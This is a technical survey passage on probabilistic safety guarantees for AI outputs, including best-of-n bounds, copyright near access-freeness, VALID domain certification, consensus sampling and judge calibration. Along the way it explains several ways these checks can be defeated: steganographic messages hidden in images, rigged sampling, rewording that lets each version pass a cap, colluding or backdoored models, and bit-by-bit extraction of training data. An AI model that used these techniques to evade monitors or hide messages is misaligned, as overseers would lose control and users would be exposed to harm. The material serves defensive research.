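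Their method estimates the heaviness of the tail, κ, from the top K of N scores, where K is about √N. It takes the next score below the top K, s, and averages the natural logarithm of (1 − s)/(1 − r) over each score r in the top K. For example, if the five highest of 16 scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, then K is 4 and s is 0.80. The ratios are 10, 5, 4 and 2, and the average of their logarithms is about 1.5.

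The system then calculates α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.94 in this example. Finally, the system picks an answer at random, weighting each one by its score in a way that depends on α. When α is close to 1, the weights are exponential, as in soft best-of-n. When α is 2, the weights rise linearly with the score, much like those of InferenceTimePessimism. At a typical setting of the remaining parameter, an answer with a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5 if the weights are exponential, but only 1.9 times the weight if α is 1.94.

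Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on GSM8K, two other sets of exam and competition questions, and a set of open-ended instructions. The exam and mathematics tests combined three base models with four reward models. In some combinations it beat all the alternatives, and in others it matched either best-of-n or InferenceTimePessimism. They acknowledge that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws, as in the example above, and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

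The method also sets α without using the true reward, so two prompts with identical scores get the same α, even if the top answers are excellent for one and flawed for the other.

### When does a bound on quality limit harm?

The regret results bound expected quality, and they bound harm only if the true reward measures harm. If that reward measures mathematical correctness or how much people like a reply, a system can have zero regret and still give dangerous advice.

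Suppose instead that the true reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The expected reward is then 1 minus the unsafe rate, so a regret of 0.02 compared with an always-safe policy means 2% of answers are unsafe. However, the theorems do not give such a figure because their constants are unspecified.

These guarantees are also weak for rare harms. If the reward model in the running example scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, it is wrong on 5% of answers, so σ² = 0.05. Since 99% of the base model's answers are safe, C is about 1.01, and √(Cσ²) is about 22%. Even ignoring the constant, this is far above the base model's 1% unsafe rate without selection.

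The ratio bound is more useful here because it needs only the base model's unsafe rate. If that rate is 1 in 100,000 on a prompt, the selected answer's unsafe rate is at most 0.1% for any n up to 100. A developer who wants a larger n can collect safety labels for the selected answers and certify n by fixed-sequence testing, starting at n = 1. In the running example, if the reward model always preferred unsafe answers, the selected answer's unsafe rate would be 1.99% at n = 2 and 2.97% at n = 3. With a limit of 2% and 95% confidence, the procedure would therefore have at most a 5% chance of certifying n = 3 or higher.

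## Can a trusted reference model bound outputs for every prompt?

The ratio bound for best-of-n compares a system with its own base model, so it gives little protection on prompts where the base model is usually unsafe. A developer can instead compare the system with a trusted reference model that has never learned the unwanted material. If the system is never much more likely than the reference model to produce a given output, it will rarely produce anything the reference model almost never produces.

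### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues call their condition for copyright protection near access-freeness. For each protected work C, it uses a safe model, meaning one trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, protected work C and output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Here k is measured in bits, so k = 3 means that p is at most 8 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. It is then at most 8 times as likely to copy C as a model that could reproduce C only by coincidence. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will print it, so the condition lets p do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a word processor isn't to blame when someone pastes copyrighted text into it.

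Training a separate safe model for every protected work would cost too much. Their construction therefore splits the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and trains one model on each half. For any work, the safe model is the one trained on the other half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

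Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and it measures how much the two distributions overlap. No output is more than 1/Z(x) times as likely under the combined model p as under q₁ or q₂. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and the two are otherwise identical. The overlap is 50%, so the combined model produces ordinary outputs twice as often as either original model and never reproduces either work.

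Calculating the minimum over all possible texts is infeasible, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a version that uses rejection sampling. It draws from a model trained on all the data and accepts an output only if its probability under that model is at most 2^k times its probability under each of q₁ and q₂. If the system redraws until it accepts an output, and the acceptance rate is ν, then an output's final probability is at most 2^k/ν times its probability under either q₁ or q₂. With k = 3 and ν = 50%, the limit is 16 times. As with other unlimited retries, the limit is useless if ν is tiny.

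### Copying despite the guarantee

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that these protections can still allow word-for-word copying. This can happen when the two models' output distributions barely overlap. Suppose q₁ always outputs a certain book when a prompt describes the book's ideas, which copyright does not protect. The other model was not trained on the book and gives its text a probability of 2^−1000. The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^−1000 for the book and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the book every time. The theorem still holds, but its bound on the ratio for this prompt is 2^1000.

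A fixed k for all prompts does not solve the problem, because it limits each answer separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, and p answers prompt i with the ith bit of its training data. The correct bit is only twice as likely as under the safe model, so p meets the condition with k = 1. Yet a user can recover a megabyte of training data with 8 million prompts. A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the correct bit can have a probability of 53.6%, and a majority vote over 5,000 repeats of each prompt would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. The same problem affects other harms that build up over a conversation, because the ratios for successive answers multiply.

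Cohen also reviews practical and legal objections. A popular work may appear in many documents, which makes it hard to confine to one half of the data. Legal scholars have argued that someone who copies a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it elsewhere. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

Cohen's alternative guarantee covers everything a user does with a model, including any number of prompts. If the same user would have had at most a β chance of copying a protected work using a model trained without it, the chance with the real model must be at most a set limit κ. Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example, can achieve this if no protected work appears in more than one example. However, κ is roughly β × e^ε × the number of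 protected works, where ε is the privacy parameter. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, κ is about 30 million times β, so Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical.

### Combining models one token at a time

For language models, Vyas and colleagues suggest combining q₁ and q₂ separately at each token. One version multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales. Suppose q₁ has memorised a passage and gives each next word in it a probability of 99.9%, while q₂ gives it 10%. The combined probability is at least 91%. The combined model therefore continues the passage for 20 words with a probability of at least 16%, compared with 10⁻²⁰ for q₂.

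Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this with CP-Fuse, a method that weights q₁ and q₂ according to the text so far. If that text is much likelier under q₁, the method gives more weight to q₂. They prove that in that case it either chooses the next token so that the two models' expected log-probabilities for the whole text become equal, or samples from q₂ alone. So if only one model has memorised a passage, the method soon gives that model less weight.

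The test of CP-Fuse used two models, each trained on a separate set of 3,000 examples until it had memorised them. On abstracts of mathematics papers, exact copying among the worst 5% of outputs averaged about 1,400 and 1,570 characters for the two unprotected models, 163 to 342 for the fixed token-by-token rule, and 49 to 56 for CP-Fuse. In a separate test, CP-Fuse solved about as many programming problems as the unprotected models. However, the balancing property does not quantify the risk of copying, and it doesn't protect a work that both models have memorised.

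*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to split the data by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to a stronger model while keeping the KL divergence from the safe model within a budget. It carries unused budget forward to later tokens, and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text that the stronger model has memorised.

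Researchers paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters and compared settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying. With the new method, 53% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 20% for CP-Fuse and 9% for the safe model alone. The comparison puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage because it was designed for two equally capable models with separate protected data. The new method took only about 1.1 times as long as Llama alone.

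A KL budget is weaker than a ratio bound. The smallest budget in these tests was 0.1 per token, or 20 for an answer of 200 tokens. If the units are nats, a budget of 20 would let an event with a probability of 2 in a billion under the safe model become certain. He et al. also tested a version that limits the ratio for every output, which gave more fluent text for the same protection but fewer supported claims. They suggest the same approach could keep a system within a permitted subject.

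### Keeping a system on topic

A health service might want its chatbot to discuss medicine but never explain how to commit tax fraud. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that language models usually accept more than 95% of on-topic requests but are much worse at refusing off-topic ones. Emde and colleagues' domain certification method limits the probability of each off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

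Their algorithm, VALID, uses a capable language model to write answers and a small guide model, trained only on permitted text, to check them. The safe models in near access-freeness read the prompt, so a user can influence them. The guide model calculates the probability of the answer alone, without the prompt. The notation is:

- L(y | x) is the probability that the capable model gives answer y to prompt x.
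- G(y) is the probability that the guide model gives to y.
- N is the number of tokens in y.
- k is the permitted log ratio, in bits per token.
- T is the maximum number of draws.
- M(y | x) is the probability that the whole system returns y.

VALID draws an answer from the capable model and accepts it if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). Otherwise it draws again, and it abstains after T rejections. For every prompt and every answer:

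M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

To prove this, consider one prompt x and one answer y. If y fails the test, the system never returns it, so M(y | x) = 0. If y passes, M(y | x) ≤ T × L(y | x), as for any filter that allows at most T draws. Passing the test also means that L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), so M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise this cap. A jailbreak can make the capable model much more likely to write a forbidden answer, but the answer then fails the test. To get a particular forbidden answer through, an attacker has to find a prompt that keeps the model's probability of writing it low. The cap also removes the need to search over prompts, which *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows can be hard even when each output's probability is easy to calculate.

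The threshold depends on length because small differences between the models' probabilities multiply with each token. In an example based on one from Emde and colleagues, the capable model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide model gives 0.05 to each on-topic token and 0.01 to each off-topic one. A ten-token on-topic answer is then 1,024 times as likely under the capable model as under the guide, and a three-token off-topic answer is 1,000 times as likely. Any limit on the total ratio that accepts the on-topic answer would also accept the off-topic one. A limit of 5 per token, or k = 2.3 bits, accepts only the on-topic answer. With one draw, this limit caps the probability of any ten-token off-topic answer at (5 × 0.01)^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

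### The medical experiment

Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the capable model and trained a guide model with 184 million parameters on about 200,000 medical questions and answers from PubMedQA. The off-topic test answers came from a general question-answering dataset with the medical categories removed. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic answers had caps below 10⁻¹⁰. Tests on Shakespeare's plays and computer science news gave similar results.

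A developer who wants every off-topic answer in the test set, including the other 5%, to have a cap below some level ε needs a stricter k. Without a certificate, Llama scored 73.4% on PubMedQA. The score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer written out in full. The scores therefore don't directly measure the quality of answers that the certified system writes itself.

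The guide model also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of medical text. On medical and biological questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the score was 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% at ε = 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the guide model's training data.

Allowing up to five draws roughly halved the rejection rate for on-topic requests in many settings. It also multiplies each cap by five, which matters little when the caps are tiny.

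### Many answers with tiny probabilities

The same harmful advice can be worded in many ways, and each wording has its own cap on its probability. Suppose an explanation of tax fraud has 34 places where either of two words would work, which gives about 17 billion versions. If each version has a cap of 10⁻¹⁰, the caps add up to 1.7, so they do not limit the total probability of producing the explanation.

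This can happen even when the certificate is correct. An attacker could ask for an explanation that makes a random choice at each of the 34 places. If the capable model complies and makes every version equally likely, each has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Every version then passes the test, so the system explains tax fraud every time.

Longer answers have much lower caps, but they can also vary more. In the per-token example, an off-topic answer passes if the capable model's average token probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A prompt that makes the wording about twice as varied at each token would therefore let the answer pass, whatever its length. It might be hard to vary the text this much and still give useful instructions, but the certificate does not rule it out.

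The experiments also suggest that the gap matters in practice. Emde and colleagues had Llama write its own answers to off-topic questions, with k again set to reject 10% of on-topic answers. For at least a tenth of the off-topic answers, the cap was more than 10 million times the probability that Llama gave the answer. With a single draw, VALID accepts any answer whose cap is at least as high as its probability, so it would have accepted all of those.

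A cap of one in a billion on each answer's probability is therefore not enough for the deployer who can tolerate only one forbidden reply a year. If 10,000 forbidden answers were each at the cap, that deployer could expect more than 3,000 forbidden replies a year.

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the caps for all forbidden answers, because there are exponentially many and nobody can describe the set precisely. The domain certificates in their experiments therefore cover only a finite list of test answers. Nazeri and colleagues face the same difficulty when they calculate a model's total probability of harm.

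If no answer is longer than N tokens, the system's risk of giving any forbidden answer is at most 2^(kN) × T × G(U), where G(U) is the guide model's total probability of forbidden answers. But the guide model is not given the question, so the ratio is large even for good answers. In the per-token example, a 100-token on-topic answer has a ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30. A threshold that accepts that answer would give a useful bound only if G(U) were far below 10⁻³⁰, and no practical amount of sampling could show that.

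### What the guide model cannot judge

The guide model does not use the prompt, so it cannot detect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is reasonable if the user asked how often to file a tax report but terrible advice if they asked how often to shower. They suggest training the capable model to repeat the subject of the question in its answers, so that the guide model can detect off-topic replies.

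An answer can also be on topic but false or unsafe. "Take this medicine with food" and "Never take this medicine with food" use nearly the same words, and a small guide model may assign both a high probability. If the assistant in the running example gives unsafe medical advice on 1% of requests, VALID may accept most of that advice because it is still about medicine. A second filter would have to check whether the advice is safe.

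The guarantee also depends on how the developer trains the guide model. If forbidden text gets into its training data, the guide model may give that text a high probability, which would raise the cap. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues also trained the guide model on answers written by Llama. This helps it recognise their style, but any forbidden material in them could weaken the certificate.

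An attacker could also try to make the capable model add text to which the guide model assigns unusually high probability. Such text is harder to find because the attacker sees only whether the system answers. The cap still holds if the attack succeeds, but it may be high for that answer.

*SCOPE* (2026) detects off-topic requests by using conformal prediction to set a rejection threshold, then accumulating evidence over a stream of requests, much as the betting test accumulates money. It worked best when the off-topic requests came from clearly different subjects. Its calibration relies on ordinary requests resembling the calibration set, and it does not cap the probability of answering a prompt written to evade detection.

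VALID can bound outputs for every prompt, but only if the developer knows in advance which model to trust. Consensus sampling compares several models and does not require the developer to know which of them are safe.

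## Can several models together limit the harm one of them does?

A developer with several capable models may suspect that one is unsafe without knowing which, and inspecting their outputs may not identify it. For example, a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture of a horse by using a secret key to choose among equally plausible details, a practice called steganography. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient test can tell such a picture from an ordinary one without the key. Output filters have the same difficulty detecting the hidden harms that Ball and colleagues construct.

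The models' probabilities can reveal a hidden message that isn't visible in a picture, because a model encoding that message is far more likely to produce that exact picture than an ordinary model is. Adam Kalai pointed out in a 2025 talk that a generative model can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular drawing of a cat, which a person who drew one could not do. Consensus sampling uses these probabilities to return only answers that several models could plausibly have produced.

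### Drawing an answer and comparing its probabilities

The developer has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability of that answer under every model.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
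4. If the system rejects the answer, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

When all the models give an answer the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the system always accepts the answer. The ratio is close to zero when one model gives an answer a high probability and the others give it almost none.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only C is unsafe. Two safe models nearly always answer A or B, and a bad model always answers C. The developer sets s = 2 and R = 4.

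| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Bad model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.363 | 69% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.297 | 67% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.340 | 2.9% |

The system draws C in 34% of rounds but accepts only 2.9% of those draws, so it returns C in 1% of rounds. It returns A in 25% of rounds and B in 20%, and rejects the draw in the other 54%. Over four rounds, the system returns C on 2.0% of requests and abstains on 8.5%. Picking a model at random and returning its answer would give C on 34% of requests.

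### Why the bad model has so little influence

Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities for an answer y, and g(y) the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). Over at most R rounds, the probability q(y) of returning y is at most R × g(y).

Now choose any s of the models. For every answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no higher than the average over the chosen models. Therefore:

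q(y) ≤ R × (average probability of y under the chosen models)

This is a ratio bound, and adding it up over the answers in an unsafe set U gives:

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the chosen models)

The inequality holds for any choice of s models, including the s safest. In the example, their average risk is 1%, so the bound is 4%, about twice the actual risk.

The proof makes no assumptions about the prompt or the unsafe set, so the bound holds for every prompt and every kind of harm that depends on a single output. The safest models can also differ between prompts. An attacker who wants a secret trigger phrase to cause harm must therefore plant it in more than k − s of the models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

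The factor f(y) cancels only if the models actually sample from the probabilities used in the test. Suppose the supplier of a bad model hides messages in pictures by rigging the model's random numbers, but reports the probabilities of an ordinary model. All the reported probabilities could then agree, and the system would accept the rigged pictures. The developer can prevent this by running the models and making the random draws itself, which is impossible with a service that returns only finished answers.

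The choice of s matters too. If two of the three models in the example always answered C and the developer still set s = 2, the system would return C on 94% of requests. Setting s = 1 requires only one safe model, but it lets the bad model block every good answer. The smallest probability for both A and B is zero, so the system would abstain on 96% of requests and answer C on the other 4%. The risk per request would stay within the 4% bound, even though every answer users saw was unsafe.

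### How often the system abstains

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers, which is the probability that a round returns something. Rounds are independent, so the probability of abstaining is:

(1 − Z)^R

In the example, Z is 0.46, and 0.54⁴ is 8.5%.

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. In the example, the overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities for each answer, or 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.91. Even if the bad model contributes a zero for every answer, the second smallest of the three probabilities can't be lower than the smaller of the two safe ones. Z is therefore at least half the overlap, or 0.455, which limits abstention to 8.8%. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar limit whenever more than half the models are safe.

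More rounds reduce abstention but raise the risk. With one round, the system in the example abstains 54% of the time and returns C 1% of the time. With unlimited rounds, it never abstains and returns C 2.2% of the time. The risk cannot rise above 2.2% because q(y) cannot exceed g(y)/Z, however many rounds the developer allows.

No other method that always answers can guarantee a smaller worst-case ratio than 1/Z, or 2.17 in the example. The probabilities g(y)/Z add up to 1, so any different distribution must give some answer y a higher probability than g(y)/Z. If the safe models are the s models that give y the lowest probabilities, their average probability for y is g(y), so the ratio exceeds 1/Z. Abstaining part of the time lowers the ratio in proportion. Consensus sampling is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no method can abstain less often without allowing a higher worst-case ratio.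 This holds only if the developer has no other information about which models are safe.

### How much can a hidden message carry?

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bad models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through one response. We can get the same output distribution as consensus sampling by first drawing R answers using only the safe models, then going through them in order and accepting each answer y with probability g(y) divided by the safe models' average probability for y. The distribution is the same because each round still returns y with probability g(y). In this version, the bad models affect only which of the R answers the system returns, or whether it abstains. That choice among R + 1 options carries at most about 2.3 bits when R is 4.

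The limit applies to each response separately. A 20-digit credit card number contains about 67 bits, so a bad model could not send it in one response but might send it over 29 or more responses. Cohen's objection to near access-freeness also applies here, because a cap on each answer does not cap what a user collects over many prompts.

### Pictures with hidden credit card numbers

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures token by token. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and made up a 20-digit card number for each. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third hid the card number in its pictures. The third source's 150 pictures looked ordinary, but a decoder with the key recovered the number from all of them.

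With s = 2, the results were as follows. The expected abstention rates come from applying the formula above to this set-up.

| Rounds allowed | Expected abstention | Measured abstention | Pictures with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the 95% intervals for the unsafe rate and the abstention rate both still extend to 12%. The observed abstention rate of 0% was partly luck, since a run of 30 prompts would include at least one abstention about 86% of the time.

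The set-up also made the task easy. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The bad source was deterministic, so it gave its own picture a probability of 1, while the ordinary model gave that exact picture a probability near 0. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a check that the mechanism works as predicted, not as a test against a strong attack.

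### Overlap on long texts

Two good models can give very different probabilities to the same long text, because small differences in style build up. Kalai and colleagues ran a synthetic test with strings of 64 bits, in which one safe source made each bit a 1 with probability 50% and the other with probability 52%. These sources overlap by about 87%. The overlap would fall to about 53% for strings of 1,000 bits and about 5% for strings of 10,000 bits.

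With an overlap of 5% and a bad model that vetoes every good answer, a system with k = 3, s = 2 and R = 4 abstains 91% of the time. Reducing the abstention rate to 10% takes about 100 rounds, and the risk could then be 40 times that of the safe models. Language models may do somewhat better than these figures, because a model given text in one punctuation style tends to continue in that style, even if it would have started differently.

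In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on real text. They fine-tuned four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify users' requests, and also trained one to three of the copies on harmful medical advice and the rest on harmless advice. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, the system answered at most 2 of 80 medical requests. With one harmful copy and s = 3, it answered 78, and one of those answers was harmful. This result is much better, but the three harmless copies differed only in their random training seed, so they probably overlapped far more than models from different companies would.

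Narang and colleagues also combined the models at each token, which almost removes the need to abstain. One rule gives each token the smallest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales. Another starts from the original model's probabilities and keeps only the changes that all the fine-tuned models made in the same direction. In a test with five harmful models and one harmless one, they compared these rules with consensus sampling on 320 medical requests:

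| Method | Requests answered | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, s = 1 | 89 | 2 |
| Smallest probability for each token | 320 | 22 |
| Shared changes from the original model | 320 | 5 |

The last rule answered every request and had a slightly lower harm rate among its answers than consensus sampling. But it falls back on the original model whenever the others disagree, so it depends on that model being safe. The smallest-probability rule has a ratio bound, but the bound grows multiplicatively with each token. If the models overlap by 95% at each token, a 200-token answer could be about 28,500 times as likely as under a safe model.

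Another way to reduce abstention, suggested by Kalai and colleagues, is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. This raises the risk bound to 2^L × R times the safe models' average risk, or about 4 million times that risk for L = 20 and R = 4. A safe model has roughly a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of encoding a given 20-digit number by accident, so the bound would still be about 4 in 100 trillion. But for a harm that safe models cause once in a thousand answers, the bound would exceed 1 and so guarantee nothing.

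They also propose building models to overlap. For instance, several large models could each write a short hint, and a small model that is unlikely to hide anything could use them to write the answer. Models overlap more naturally on short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. But if only one model can solve a hard problem, consensus sampling will usually reject its solution, because the probabilities look the same as they would for an attack.

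### When the models share a flaw

The bound multiplies the risk of the safest models, so it is weak when even those models are often unsafe. In his talk, Adam Kalai guessed that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken and said that multiplying such a figure by 10 would not be very useful. He thinks the bound is more promising for harms that a well-aligned model would almost never cause, such as planting a hidden flaw in code.

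How much several models can limit harm depends largely on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose each of three models always answers unsafely on 1% of requests and never on the rest. If no two models fail on the same request, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returns an unsafe answer. If their failures are independent, two or more models fail on about 3 requests in 10,000, and only those requests can get an unsafe answer. If all three fail on the same 1% of requests, the system can answer unsafely on all of them.

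Evidence on ordinary mistakes suggests that models' failures are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

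Models can all agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models from different families gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, but only 77% of the time on difficult science questions from GPQA and 70% on exam questions from MMLU-Pro.

These studies measured unintentional errors, and unrelated models are less likely to share a message hidden with one attacker's key than to share such errors. But models trained on the same poisoned data could share a backdoor, and Narang and colleagues warn that one actor could pose as several data suppliers to create false agreement. A developer who avoids this by choosing very different models will probably also reduce the overlap between them, and so make them abstain more often.

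### Answering instead of abstaining

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Their alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling (first posted in December 2025), runs the same R rounds but always returns an answer. If it rejects every draw, it takes up to s of the rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each answer, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the answer with the highest total.

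In the example with answers A, B and C, this last step compares two of the four rejected answers by the highest probability any model gives each. That probability is 1 for C, 0.59 for A and 0.49 for B, so the system returns C whenever C is one of the two. This happens in 49% of the cases that would otherwise end in abstention, so the unsafe rate rises from 2.0% to 6.2%, above the 4% bound for consensus sampling.

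The guarantee therefore has an extra term. If ρ is the probability that the last step returns an unsafe answer, then:

q(U) ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

Cui and colleagues assume that most of the models are safe, and argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. But the term is small only if Z is also reasonably large, in which case consensus sampling would seldom abstain anyway. If Z is one in a million, as it could be for long texts, the system still reaches the last step 99.9% of the time after 1,000 rounds, and the proof does not guarantee that ρ is below 1.

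Their experiments built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests and simulated the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. They recorded whether a safe or an unsafe model wrote each answer, without judging the answer itself. The figures below for unsafe models are 100% minus the sum of the two published rates.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstention |
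|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues report a large gain in safety, but their safe rate counts every abstention as a failure. The new method returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models per request as the baseline did. Of the answers that users would see, however, 17% came from unsafe models, compared with 28% for the baseline. Under collusion, the figures were 32% and 91%. The new method may therefore suit a service in which a missing answer is a serious problem and an occasional bad one is tolerable. It is a poor choice for code that could contain a hidden flaw, where a refusal does much less harm than a bad answer.

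Another version learns from feedback. When someone finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and leaves that model out of similar tasks. In the simulations, the models it identified were unsafe about 90% of the time. This can help with harms that people eventually discover, but not with a hidden message that nobody finds.

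## When do calibrated guarantees fail in use?

Methods that set a threshold by calibration need labelled examples, unlike consensus sampling. Their guarantees hold only if the labels are correct and the examples resemble later requests. Either condition can fail unnoticed, because the filter keeps accepting and rejecting answers as before.

### A judge that overlooks harm

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers often have a model label the calibration outputs. Calibration then limits the rate of outputs that this judge calls unsafe. Let R be the true unsafe rate, J the share of outputs that the judge flags, and m the share of unsafe outputs that it overlooks. The judge correctly flags a share (1 − m)R of all outputs, so:

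J ≥ (1 − m)R, and therefore R ≤ J/(1 − m)

If a judge misses a fraction m of unsafe outputs, a certificate that the rate it flags as unsafe, J, is at most α guarantees only that the true unsafe rate, R, is at most α/(1 − m). With α = 1%, the bound on R is 1.25% if the judge misses a fifth of unsafe outputs and 5% if it misses four-fifths. False alarms do not invalidate the bound, but they make the system refuse more than it needs to.

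The relevant m is the one for outputs that get past the filter, which can be much higher than m in the judge's own tests. In the running example, the filter lets through 5 of the 100 unsafe answers in 10,000 requests. Suppose the judge overlooks 20 of the 100. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, the judge catches about 4 of the 5. If the filter misses only answers that the judge also overlooks, the judge catches none and the measured risk is zero. C-SafeGen is especially vulnerable because it measures risk with its own guardrail.

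Wrong labels can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose 100 answers are unsafe, but the judge labels only the 80 blatant ones as unsafe, and the developer calibrates the filter to miss 5% of those 80. The filter then misses 4 blatant answers, but it might also miss half of the 20 subtle ones, which would make its true miss rate 14%.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

A small random sample of human labels can be used to estimate how often the judge misses unsafe answers. Every unsafe answer is either flagged or missed, so the true risk is at most the share of answers flagged plus the share that are unsafe but missed. Suppose the judge flags 0.4% of 100,000 answers, and reviewers check 2,000 of the answers at random and find 10 unsafe ones that it missed. The exact binomial upper limit on the missed share is 0.85% at 95% confidence, so the true risk is at most about 1.25%.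 If the reviewers also find 2 safe answers that the judge wrongly flagged, the best estimate of the risk is 0.4% + 0.5% − 0.1% = 0.8%.

The number of human labels still determines how small a risk the developer can certify. If the reviewers found no overlooked answers in 2,000, the upper limit on the rate of overlooked answers would be 0.15%, no matter how many answers the judge had processed.

Another approach accepts the judge's verdict only when it is likely to be reliable. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) use human-labelled cases to calibrate how confident a model judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. Cases where the judge is less confident go to a stronger judge. This is meant to guarantee that the accepted verdicts agree with human ones at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

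A guarantee of overall agreement between a judge and reviewers is weak when harms are rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the reviewers 99% of the time and misses every unsafe answer. A developer who wants to rely on a judge needs a separate limit on its errors among unsafe answers.

### When the prompts change

Suppose a threshold limits the risk to 1% on the calibration traffic, and 3% of requests are then replaced by a kind absent from the calibration set. If the system fails on all the new requests, the risk can reach 4%. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show more generally that the risk after a change is at most the original limit α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. They note that this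 bound is useful only if the developer knows the distance or has a tight upper bound on it.

When the developer knows how the mix of prompts has changed, weighted calibration can correct for the change. Suppose a calibration set has 900 general medical questions and 100 about drug doses, but half of later questions are about doses. Each dosing question in the set gets a weight of 5 (50% divided by 10%), and each general question gets 0.56 (50% divided by 90%). If a threshold gives an error rate of 0.2% on general questions and 10% on dosing questions, the average error rate is 1.2% without the weights and 5.1% with them. The developer can then see that the threshold is too loose for the new mix.

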